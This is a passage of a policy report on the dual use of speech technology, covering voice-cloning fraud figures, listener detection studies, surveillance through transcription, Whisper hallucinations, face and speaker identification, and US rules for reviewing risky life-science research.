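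The robocall is the only case with a known tool and a known maker. In most of the others, someone heard a convincing voice on a call and later concluded that a machine had made it. That conclusion has become more plausible since 2019 because cloning is now cheaper and better. Victims also have a reason to prefer it, since being fooled by advanced technology is less embarrassing than being fooled by a human impersonator.

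### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the public. Its report on 2025 was the first to separate out complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. That was roughly 2% of the about 1,009,000 complaints the center received and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

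Voice cloning accounts for an unknown part of that 4%, since complaints that mention AI may instead involve chatbot-written messages or fabricated celebrity videos. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that about $632 million of the losses came from investment scams. Losses were far smaller in the categories closest to the cases above. AI-related business email compromise, in which someone poses as an executive or supplier to divert a company's payments, cost just over $30 million. PPC Land puts losses from distress scams, in which a relative is supposedly in trouble, at more than $5 million.

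These numbers depend on what victims noticed. Victims may not suspect AI when they hear a perfect clone, or may blame AI for the work of a human mimic. The FBI says its totals may be too low. The $129 million alleged in the New York indictment is about four times the 2025 figure for AI-related business email compromise, which suggests how low the totals may be. The comparison is rough, because the alleged thefts cover more than one year and the companies may not have complained to the center.

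The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, classifies frauds by the story the scammer tells, so an "imposter" is anyone who pretends to be somebody else, by whatever means. For 2025 the FTC (2026) recorded more than a million reports of imposter scams, with losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than the year before. Reports of fake government agencies rose 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice. The FTC says other imposters reached people through email, social media and search results.

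Roughly four in five people who reported an imposter scam lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz. If about 200,000 people lost a total of $3.5 billion, the average loss was around $17,500, or 25 times the median. A small number of very large losses therefore accounts for most of the total, and one well-executed fraud against a rich person or a company can take more money than thousands of ordinary calls.

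Many victims never report fraud, and an official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* calls reported losses a fraction of the real ones. The FTC's database also collects reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's could count some losses twice. India's government publishes no separate figure for voice cloning either, according to Seth. Any precise figure for losses to cloned voices is therefore an estimate based on other data.

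### Whether listeners can recognise a clone

Experiments give firmer evidence on the narrower question of how often a clone passes for a real voice. Barrington and her colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from two short recordings of each. They had the clones repeat what the speakers had said in other recordings, using Whisper to transcribe any unscripted speech.

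In one test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that person's voice, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two real clips of one person the figure was 100%, and for two different people with similar voices it was 11%.

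Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Those error rates make a listener's suspicion almost worthless as an alarm. Suppose that one call in every hundred from a relative is a clone, which is surely far too high for most families. By Bayes's rule, the chance that a call is a clone, given that the listener judges it to be AI, is

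$$\frac{0.608 \times 0.01}{0.608 \times 0.01 + 0.326 \times 0.99} \approx 0.018$$

The first product in the denominator covers clones the listener catches, and the second covers real calls the listener wrongly rejects. Fewer than one in fifty suspicious calls would be fraudulent, so people would soon learn to ignore their suspicions.

The experiment differed from a real fraud in ways that made detection both easier and harder. The participants were concentrating on the voices, nobody was frightening them, and the sound was better than on a telephone, all of which should have helped. But they were listening to strangers, whereas a mother who has heard her daughter speak for years may notice that the rhythm is wrong. Longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge, and Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This is sensible advice against a typed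 script but probably less useful against a person speaking through voice conversion.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared clones with AI voices that copied nobody in particular. They again used ElevenLabs and ran three experiments, each with 50 British listeners who classified every voice as human or AI-generated.

| Experiment | Real voices called human | Clones called human | Generic AI voices called human |
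|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic voices | 81% | – | 41% |
| Real voices and clones | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three kinds | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Psychologists separate a listener's ability from any general tendency to answer "human" with a measure called $d'$ (pronounced "d prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of real voices that the listener calls human, $F$ is the share of AI voices that the listener calls human, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal bell curve. A listener who cannot tell the two apart calls both human equally often and has a $d'$ of zero. For real voices and clones, the average shares of 62% and 58% give a $d'$ of 0.31 − 0.20, or about 0.1. This matches the average Lavan and colleagues report and is too close to zero to distinguish from guessing. For generic voices, they report a $d'$ of 1.3.

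The study's design favored the clones. Each voice spoke only one sentence, and the researchers made each clone from about four minutes of clean speech and regenerated clips with obvious faults. They also removed breaths and other noises from the human recordings, which may have made them sound less real. A careful fraudster would also select good clips, but could not remove those noises from the real voice the victim remembers.

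Generic voices may have caught up since Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested preset voices from the company Play.ht on the opening lines of bank, tax and prize scams. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The sample was tiny and included only two artificial and two human speakers, so one odd voice could have changed the result substantially. Still, a preset voice can evidently sound human enough for the start of a fake call from a bank, though it cannot imitate a specific person, such as the victim's daughter.

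The largest recent study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), used a public listening game to collect 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players on 138 systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, slightly fewer than the 72.9% in a similar game from 2021, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical of all recordings, and they consider this loss of trust a greater danger than the deception itself.

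Their interpretation is plausible, although the players chose to take part and the two games used different recordings. The figure for fakes was steady overall but varied between systems. Players recognised only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services and 65.9% of those from models that generate speech token by token, as many open models now do. Fakes from older designs were easier to recognise. The voices that fraudsters can most easily obtain are therefore among the hardest to recognise as fake.

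Practice doesn't seem to help much. Players scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, but the increase may be because better listeners kept playing. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech without making their answers more accurate. The studies also disagree on what to listen for. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, breathing was the only useful cue for voices, but Barrington and colleagues found that their least accurate listeners relied on it heavily.

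A better defence is to verify the caller's identity without relying on the voice. Seth advises hanging up and calling back on a saved number, and the professor in Arshad's article recommends a family safe word, either of which would also work against a human mimic.

### Voices as passwords

Some banks accept a telephone caller whose speaker embedding is close enough to the one they hold for the customer. A fraudster can pass this check with a clone that scores above the bank's threshold, without having to convince a relative or invent an emergency.

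Voice cloning is rather well suited to passing a bank's voice check, because developers judge their clones by much the same score that the bank uses to verify callers. The bank can raise its threshold, but it will then reject more genuine customers who have a cold or are calling from a noisy street.

Journalists and researchers have shown that cloned voices can fool systems that identify people by voice. In February 2023 Joseph Cox of Vice used an ElevenLabs clone of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account by telephone. He also had to give his date of birth, which a fraudster could often find. Later that year Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published an attack that modified cloned speech to get past systems designed to reject it. The attack succeeded up to 99% of the time within six attempts against some systems, but much less often against a commercial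 service from Amazon.

These demonstrations prove that a determined attacker can get past voice authentication, but they are little evidence of how often criminals do. Customers who lose money this way may never learn how the thief passed the check. A bank can drop voice authentication, as OpenAI has urged, regardless of what synthesis developers decide to release. That would remove a kind of fraud that requires a cloned voice, or at least a recording.

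### What people gain from synthetic voices

A preset synthetic voice lets someone who has lost the ability to speak converse again, but they sound like somebody else, and perhaps like every other user of the same device. A clone can let them speak in their own voice. Doctors used Voice Engine this way for the young patient, and people with a progressive disease can record themselves for a clone while they still speak clearly.

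Dubbing needs cloning only if the speaker is to keep their own voice in the new language. A company that translates training videos loses very little by using a preset voice, but an actor or a popular video presenter might lose a good deal. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) also lists language and dialect learning among the benefits of cloning. A learner can copy the pronunciation of a preset voice, though hearing their own voice speak fluent Portuguese may be more encouraging.

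Software can read text aloud without cloning anyone's voice. Lavan and colleagues mention screen readers, which let blind and partially sighted people use websites and books, and the voices of assistants and customer service lines. They also mention Daisy, an artificial character that the telephone company O2 created to waste scammers' time. All of these can use preset voices, and they probably reach far more people than cloning does, because many more people use a screen reader or an automated telephone line than have lost their voice. However, the number of users doesn't measure how much each one benefits, and a patient who gets their own voice back gains something that no preset voice can provide.

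In most good uses of voice cloning, the person whose voice is copied wants the copy, which makes these uses easier to separate from fraud. A developer can ask that person for consent, which a fraudster imitating a minister or a grandchild would have trouble obtaining. But OpenAI requires the person to read out a fixed sentence, and a patient who can no longer speak cannot do this, so the people with the strongest claim to a cloned voice may fail the check.

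## How recognition is misused

Hardly anyone asks the people in a recording for consent before transcribing it, whereas a developer can ask for consent before someone clones a voice. Recognition also leaves no forged call that could alert the victim, so people may lose a job or be jailed overnight without learning that software flagged them. The risk depends largely on whether the software works out what people said, who they are or how they feel.

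### Searching calls by their words

An agency can record far more calls than its staff can listen to. If it held 200 million hours of audio, one person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 100,000 years to hear it all, so the agency would have to choose its suspects before listening to their calls.

Transcription removes that limit. Software turns each call into text and indexes every word by recording and time. An analyst can then search for a name or a place and get results in seconds, including calls by people nobody had suspected. The text is also easy to store. At 150 words a minute, 200 million hours of continuous talk would come to 1.8 trillion words, or very roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, compared with thousands of terabytes for the audio.

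Governments were transcribing and searching calls well before Whisper. The Intercept reported in 2015, from documents Edward Snowden leaked, that America's National Security Agency could turn calls into rough transcripts and search them. In 2021 the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported that American jails used Verus, which transcribes prisoners' calls with Amazon's hosted service and searches them for keywords.

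These cases support OpenAI's forecast that the cost of transcription does not limit surveillance, at least for a rich state. If a rented processor costs $2 an hour and transcribes 100 hours of audio in that time, transcribing 200 million hours would cost about $4 million, which an intelligence agency can afford. The forecast looks weaker for a small police force or a suspicious employer. At two cents per hour of audio, either could transcribe every call it records, and with a downloaded model it would not need a supplier's approval.

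### Palestinian calls on Microsoft's cloud

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The archive is one of the largest known collections of intercepted calls. The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained leaked Microsoft documents.

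Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. After its commander met Microsoft's chief executive in 2021, the unit began building a separate area in Azure, aiming to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

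Three intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit's archive had helped the army plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found the excuse in the archive. Several sources said that the archive had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

In May, Microsoft (2025) said that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including language translation, and had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza. After the August reports, it hired a law firm to investigate. It cut off some of the services on 25 September, according to ARY News' *Microsoft trims service to Israel over Gaza surveillance* (2025). Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's account. Capital Brief reports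 that this evidence concerned storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Those findings are hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's earlier denial that Microsoft stored or processed data for it.

The evidence for transcription is weaker than the evidence for storage. The +972 article doesn't mention transcription, but Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance* reports that the military transcribes and translates the calls and messages it collects, then cross-checks them with its own targeting systems. OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, refers only to "AI techniques". The military very probably transcribes some calls, since translation software usually works from text, but these accounts don't identify the recogniser or show how many calls it processed.

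Microsoft could withdraw its services because it hosted the data, but it did so only after journalists told it what to look for, and by then the archive may have been gone. The Guardian, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the country within days of the first story, and that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft concedes that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers. If the unit used an open recogniser, no supplier could have switched it off, but storing so much audio seems to have been the harder problem.

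### Words that nobody spoke

Recognition can also do harm when nobody misuses it. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper hallucinates, which means writing fluent text that matches nothing in the recording. They took interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the audio into 13,140 segments averaging ten seconds and transcribed them with OpenAI's hosted Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so they compared two runs to find likely hallucinations and checked those by hand.

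Hallucinations appeared in 187 segments, or 1.4%, which is almost five segments an hour across nearly 40 hours of recordings. The method would miss any hallucination that was the same in both transcriptions, so the true rate may have been higher.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of Whisper's hallucinations harmful, because they described violence, made up facts about people or imitated an authority. One participant said that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper added several sentences, including one about a "terror knife" in which he had "killed a number of people". An analyst searching an archive of calls for "knife" would find that sentence, and the speaker would have no chance to correct it.

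Hallucinations were more common when speakers left long silences, as people with aphasia often do. The recognition formula given earlier helps explain why. Whisper chooses each piece of text using $p(y_j \mid \text{audio}, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$. Silence carries almost no information about the next word, so this probability is close to $p(y_j \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$, and the model continues the sentence as a text generator would.

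Later versions of Whisper still do this. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on clips without speech. It produced words for 61.9% of the near-silent clips, 97.0% of the music and 89.9% of other sounds. The figures vary widely between studies, partly because only some count a stray full stop as a hallucination. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same model, while *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier result of 40.3%.

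Newer recognisers do better, but many still invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which concerns whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper model, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of noise-only files. Its own system did so for 4.5%, on files that its developers had selected. Closed models also invent text. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark for audio models, researchers asked what the speaker was saying in a recording with no intelligible speech. GPT-4o's audio model produced a sentence about tuition costs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced one about a film. The question may have contributed to these answers by assuming that somebody was speaking.

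Tests on noise exaggerate the danger to ordinary users, who mostly record people talking. The 1.4% rate that Koenecke and colleagues found in interviews is a better guide, although it dates from 2023. Xie, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, still count hallucination as one of the two main practical problems with recognisers built on language models. Even a rare error matters in a medical record. Healthcare Brew (2024) warns that invented text could misrepresent patients with speech disorders in their assessments. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that one Whisper-based tool for doctors deleted the original audio, so a doctor who doubted a sentence would have no recording to check it against.

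Training a model to write nothing when there is no speech can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose makers had added non-speech audio to its training. It wrote words on only 16.7% of the near-silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of short phrases that the audio actually contained, compared with 69.8% for the model it was based on. Zolkepli then trained versions on both non-speech audio and synthetic speech containing commonly hallucinated phrases, such as "thank you for watching", so that they would also learn when to transcribe those phrases. The best version wrote words on 2.4% of the near-silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases.

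Open weights have mixed effects on this problem. OpenAI can correct its hosted service but not the copies people have already downloaded. Whisper's faults can also spread because other developers train new recognisers on its transcripts. But open weights also let outsiders look for the cause and try repairs. Aparin and colleagues altered Whisper's internal activations while it ran and reduced its hallucination rate on non-speech clips from 86.9% to 27.3%, though it became slightly less accurate on speech. They could not have done that through a service that returned only text.

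### Recognising a voice

A bank's voice check compares a caller with one stored customer. Speaker identification may compare a recording with everyone in a database, which gives it many more chances to be wrong. If two strangers' voices match by mistake with probability $f$, a search among $N$ strangers produces $Nf$ false matches on average. If $f$ is one in 10,000 and the database holds a million people, the search produces an average of 100 false matches. A stricter threshold shortens the list but makes the software more likely to miss the right person. An agency that also knows where a call came from can eliminate most of the names, which is one reason identification is more useful to a state than to a private individual.

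Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that Chinese police were building a national database of voices with help from the speech company iFlytek. By combining such a database with transcription, the police could learn both what someone said and who said it, even if the speaker had borrowed a phone.

OpenAI has separated speech recognition from speaker identification within a single model. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, the company said it had trained the model to refuse to identify people by their voices. Microsoft's open VibeVoice recogniser labels speakers without naming them. *VibeVoice ASR* promotes the result as "searchable, speaker-attributed transcripts" of meetings and interviews, and police could produce the same kind of transcript from intercepted calls.

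### Recognising a face

Technology companies have been more cautious about faces than about speech. In December 2018 Google said its cloud business would not offer general-purpose face recognition before working through "important technology and policy questions", and that it wanted to avoid abuse. It had begun selling synthetic speech with preset voices earlier that year.

In June 2022, Microsoft restricted its face recognition service, which it had already been selling. New customers had to apply and describe an acceptable use. Microsoft applied similar rules to its custom synthetic voices but left its preset voices generally available. So it restricted software that could identify or imitate a real person, whether the model analyzed media or generated it.

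Clearview AI, an American start-up, built roughly the face search tool that Google had declined to offer. It collected more than three billion photographs from social networks and other websites without asking the people in them. A police officer could upload a picture of a stranger and get matching photographs, with links that often revealed the person's name. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using Clearview in the previous year, so Google's decision had evidently not kept face search from the police.

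A database of that size also makes mistakes likely. Even if only one comparison in 100 million were wrong, a search through three billion photographs would return about 30 false matches. Even if police treat such a match only as a lead, they can still arrest the wrong person. The same month as the Times report, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for theft after a different face recognition system matched him to a blurred image from a shop's camera.

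Glasses could give private individuals the same ability. In 2019 Biometric Update described a pair that could match up to 15 faces at once against a database of up to a million. In June 2026 WIRED reported in *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* that it had found unreleased face recognition code in the glasses' companion app, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times. The article traced the core of the code back to January.

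Next Reality's *Meta Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* explains that Meta's NameTag system reduced a face to 2,048 numbers and compared them with stored faces, much as speaker identification compares voices. Meta had not enabled it for customers, but an outside researcher added a face to the database by hand and got the app to recognise it. Meta removed the code the day after WIRED's report. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company denied the timing was related.

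WIRED had also asked whether Meta had already created the database of faces, and Meta declined to answer. How dangerous such glasses would be depends largely on whose faces are in the database. A database limited to the wearer's friends could help somebody with poor eyesight, while one built from social media profiles could let the wearer identify strangers at a protest or outside a clinic, as 75 civil society groups had warned in April.

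The glasses Meta announced in September 2026, listed in *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), still lacked face recognition, although Next Reality notes that Meta has not ruled it out permanently. In October, *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026) reported a growing number of bans and investigations. Google, Microsoft and Meta all offered generative tools while limiting or withholding software that names people, so the contrast between Whisper and Voice Engine does not hold across the industry.

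### Guessing how people feel

Emotion recognition is the attempt to infer a person's mood from their face or voice. Microsoft removed it from its face service in 2022, along with features that guessed traits such as age and gender. Its stated reasons included privacy and a lack of agreement among scientists on what "emotions" are. A 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, so software that looks for scowls would miss most anger.

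Emotion recognition could still harm people if it became more accurate. An employer could mark down a call centre worker whom the system mistook for bored, but it could also punish a worker whose boredom was real and well hidden. European law already restricts emotion recognition at work and in schools. A developer cannot easily prevent such uses by withholding a finished emotion recogniser, because the encoder of an ordinary speech recogniser can preserve rhythm and intonation, and an outsider could train a small emotion classifier on its output.

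### Who can misuse recognition

Someone who wants to misuse a recogniser usually needs more than the model.

| Capability | What else the misuser needs | Who usually has it | Who else might get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Recordings of other people's conversations | Intelligence agencies, prisons, employers | A jealous partner with a hidden phone |
| Speaker identification | A recording and a set of named voices | Police, banks, telephone companies | Someone comparing an anonymous caller with public videos |
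| Face identification | A photograph and a database of named faces | Governments, social networks | A customer of a face search website |
| Voice cloning | A few seconds of one person's voice | Almost anybody | – |

Mass speech recognition has far fewer potential misusers than voice cloning, because almost nobody outside a government or a telephone company can collect a million calls, while a fraudster can find a usable voice sample on social media in a few minutes. But each of these misusers can harm many more people. They are also the hardest to stop by withholding a model, because a state can buy a recogniser or build its own.

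The main exception is stalkers, who do not have to collect photographs because PimEyes, a public website, lets customers search the web for a face. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to PimEyes and a language model, and showed that they could find the names and addresses of strangers they passed. They did not publish their code. Clearview had earlier let investors and their acquaintances try its app, and the New York Times reported that the billionaire John Catsimatidis used it to identify his daughter's date.

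These people depended on a database that somebody else had built and hosted, so its operator could have refused them. A published face recognition model without a database would have helped them much less. No comparable public search engine for voices seems to exist yet, although someone could build one from recordings of the many named speakers in podcasts and online videos.

Abusive partners and employers can misuse transcription without a database. Someone who secretly records a household for months would struggle to listen to it all, but an open recogniser can make the recordings searchable on a laptop without anyone else knowing. This is probably the clearest marginal risk of releasing a recogniser, and it is hard to measure because victims rarely discover the misuse.

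### Captions and smaller languages

Open transcription has many ordinary users. Zolkepli reports that people download Whisper large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival. Deaf people can use a local recogniser to caption a conversation without an internet connection, and a journalist can transcribe a confidential interview without sending it to a company.

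Whisper covers 99 languages. Two open models from Nvidia are more accurate but cover only 25, nearly all of them European. Zolkepli tested Whisper on short samples from 58 languages and found a character error rate below 15% in 35 of them. This rate is the number of wrong, missing or extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. Whisper's transcripts are therefore still not dependable in many other languages. Another open model, Omnilingual ASR, covers more than 1,600 languages.

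Open weights also let people adapt a recogniser to speech that its developer neglected. In Malaysia, speakers often mix Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil in one sentence, and local developers have trained versions of Whisper on such speech. *AS-ASR* (2025) adapts Whisper for people with aphasia, using a model small enough to run on a local device. A commercial supplier might never consider serving either group worth the expense.

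Better coverage of a minority language can also put its speakers at risk. They have some privacy if the police cannot find enough interpreters to monitor their calls. An open recogniser trained to caption the speakers' videos could take that privacy away.

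## How the life sciences review dual-use research

Biologists have faced dual-use problems for longer than speech developers have. For example, an experiment that explains how a virus spreads may also help somebody make it spread. Since 2004, American scientific bodies and officials have tried several ways of deciding which experiments need review. They have gradually stopped relying on lists of dangerous organisms and now look mainly at what an experiment might produce.

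### Seven experiments of concern

The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the geneticist who chaired the committee, identified seven "experiments of concern." Each is defined by its result rather than by the organism involved: making a vaccine ineffective, making a microbe resistant to useful drugs, making it more harmful, making it spread more easily, changing which species it infects, helping it evade detection, and turning it into a weapon.

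The committee wanted local panels to approve such experiments before they began. It proposed giving the job to Institutional Biosafety Committees, which already checked genetic engineering at about 400 American institutions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, the report also recommended a national advisory board, which became the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

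The National Research Council committee preferred oversight to prohibition. It argued that nobody could define in advance, "in categorical terms", the difference between legitimate and forbidden research, because biologists use many of the same methods to weaken a virus for a vaccine as they would to make a weapon. The committee also thought it futile to restrict dangerous microbes the way governments restrict uranium, since the equipment and skills had already spread around the world.

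### Two papers on bird flu

The advisory board's best-known case began in the autumn of 2011. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had each led a team that produced forms of H5N1 bird flu able to spread between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), America's main funder of medical research, had paid for both studies. Kawaoka had submitted his paper to Nature, and Fouchier his to Science.

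In December the board recommended that the journals publish the papers without the experimental details. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) gives the board's reasons as bioterrorism and the risk of an accidental release. SEJ's *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* adds that the board expected full publication to draw more laboratories into the work, making an accident more likely. Withholding the details was a weak safeguard against this, because the news that the experiments had worked was already public and could attract other laboratories by itself.

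The World Health Organization then called 22 experts to Geneva in February 2012. Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that they disagreed with the board and favoured publishing both papers in full. One problem they saw with leaving out the details was that some health officials and researchers would still need them, and the experts doubted that anyone could quickly set up a system to share them across so many countries.

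The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further revision. According to the NIH, the board had also received unpublished data on the disease, advice from more influenza specialists and security information. Since both the papers and the evidence had changed, the reversal does not prove that the first decision was wrong.

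CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reports that even after the American decision, the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to Science. The government later gave permission, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

The timing of the review did at least as much damage as the censorship that accounts of the dispute often emphasize. Had reviewers examined the proposals, they could have asked for a safer strain or a different experiment. By December 2011 the viruses existed, and the journals' editors and referees had read the papers, so the board could only recommend changes to the text. Influenza researchers did voluntarily pause related work, but only after the experiments that had caused the alarm. Yandell notes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the pause lasted until January 2013, shortly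 before the government announced new rules.

Limited distribution was never fairly tested, because the board recommended withholding the details before anyone had decided who should receive them, who would check the recipients, or what would happen if a recipient shared them.

### From 15 agents to a wider net

The U.S. government issued its first general review policy in the same week as the board's reversal. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required review of experiments that involved one of 15 listed agents and could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven listed effects. The agents included the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The effects, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, were close to those in the Fink report.

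Requiring both conditions kept the number of reviews small. A laboratory could study the structure of the Ebola virus without extra review, because the work produced none of the listed effects. But the rule also exempted from review an experiment that made seasonal influenza more dangerous, because seasonal influenza was not on the list of agents.

Funding agencies screened projects by reviewing new proposals and progress reports. If a project met both conditions, they asked whether someone could directly misuse its results to cause serious and widespread harm. They could then ask for a different experimental design, tighter laboratory security, or a plan for when and where to publish. If these measures weren't enough, they could request voluntary redaction, classify the research, or withdraw funding. The power to redact was weak, because a researcher who refused could lose a grant but could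 still legally publish unclassified work.

A 2014 policy made research institutions responsible for more of the screening, and a 2017 policy also required government departments to review work that could create pandemic pathogens. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined and expanded these rules, dividing the research it covered into two categories.

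Category 1 kept the 2012 design, with a longer list of agents and nine effects. The list included every agent already subject to federal security rules and most other microbes that require high-security laboratories. Category 2 dealt with pandemics and had no fixed list of agents. It covered work that would make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity, if the pathogen could spread widely and uncontrollably among people or the experiment might make it able to. It also covered reviving extinct pandemic pathogens.

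The researcher assessed the project when applying for funding. If the funding agency was interested, a panel of at least five people at the researcher's institution checked the assessment, weighed the benefits against the risks and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The agency reviewed the plan, normally within 90 days. For Category 2 projects, it also needed advice from a panel in its parent department, whose members could not report directly to the head of the unit offering the funding. One condition for approval was that no safer method could answer the same scientific question equally well. If a project unexpectedly became dangerous after it began, the researcher had to stop and start the review again.

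Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of federal oversight, gave the policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports a less favourable view from a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, researchers and compliance staff. The participants supported the policy's aims but found key terms undefined and worried that two institutions would read the same rule differently. One said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". Unlike Lipsitch, who was judging the text as an expert on the risks, they would have had to explain it to a scientist with a particular experiment.

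The policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump ordered its replacement the day before. As Kuiken (2025) explains in a report for Congress, the NIH then announced that it would end or suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new and more harmful properties.

### The 2026 policy

The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents and applies to any biological agent that can harm people, animals, plants, materials or natural resources. It still lists seven outcomes, which follow the 2012 list of effects almost word for word, so its description of the change as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one is only partly accurate.

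To count as dangerous gain-of-function research, a project must aim for one of these outcomes, achieve it or have a "substantial risk" of achieving it. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a large loss of farm trade. The new rule keeps the old rule's requirements of a listed effect and a serious threat, but no longer requires a listed agent.

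The larger change is that the 2026 policy bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research altogether. Under the 2012 and 2024 policies, dangerous work could go ahead if the benefits justified the risks and the researcher took enough precautions. The 2026 policy also bars federal money for life-science research in countries of concern or with certain foreign institutions and people. "Potential" gain-of-function research, which might lead to one of the outcomes, may receive money after an independent federal body confirms that it falls outside the ban.

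| Rule | What brings a project under review | Who reviews it | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 (a proposal) | One of seven kinds of experiment | Local biosafety committee | Refusing approval |
| 2012 policy | A listed agent and a listed effect | Funding agency | Classification or loss of funding |
| 2024 policy | A listed agent and effect, or a possible pandemic pathogen | Institution, then agency; also the department for pandemic work | Loss of funding, including for other projects |
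| 2026 policy | One of seven outcomes and possible serious harm to society | Researcher and institution, then a single federal body | A funding ban, and up to five years without federal life-science money |

Screening now starts before the application. The lead researcher must state in writing whether the project meets either definition, and the institution must certify the statement. For potential gain-of-function research, the researcher and an institutional panel prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits, then a full assessment if the agency is considering the project. The federal body should make its recommendation within 90 days. It can seek changes to the experiment, and the researcher must accept the resulting conditions to receive funding. A researcher who later finds that the work may fall under the ban must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

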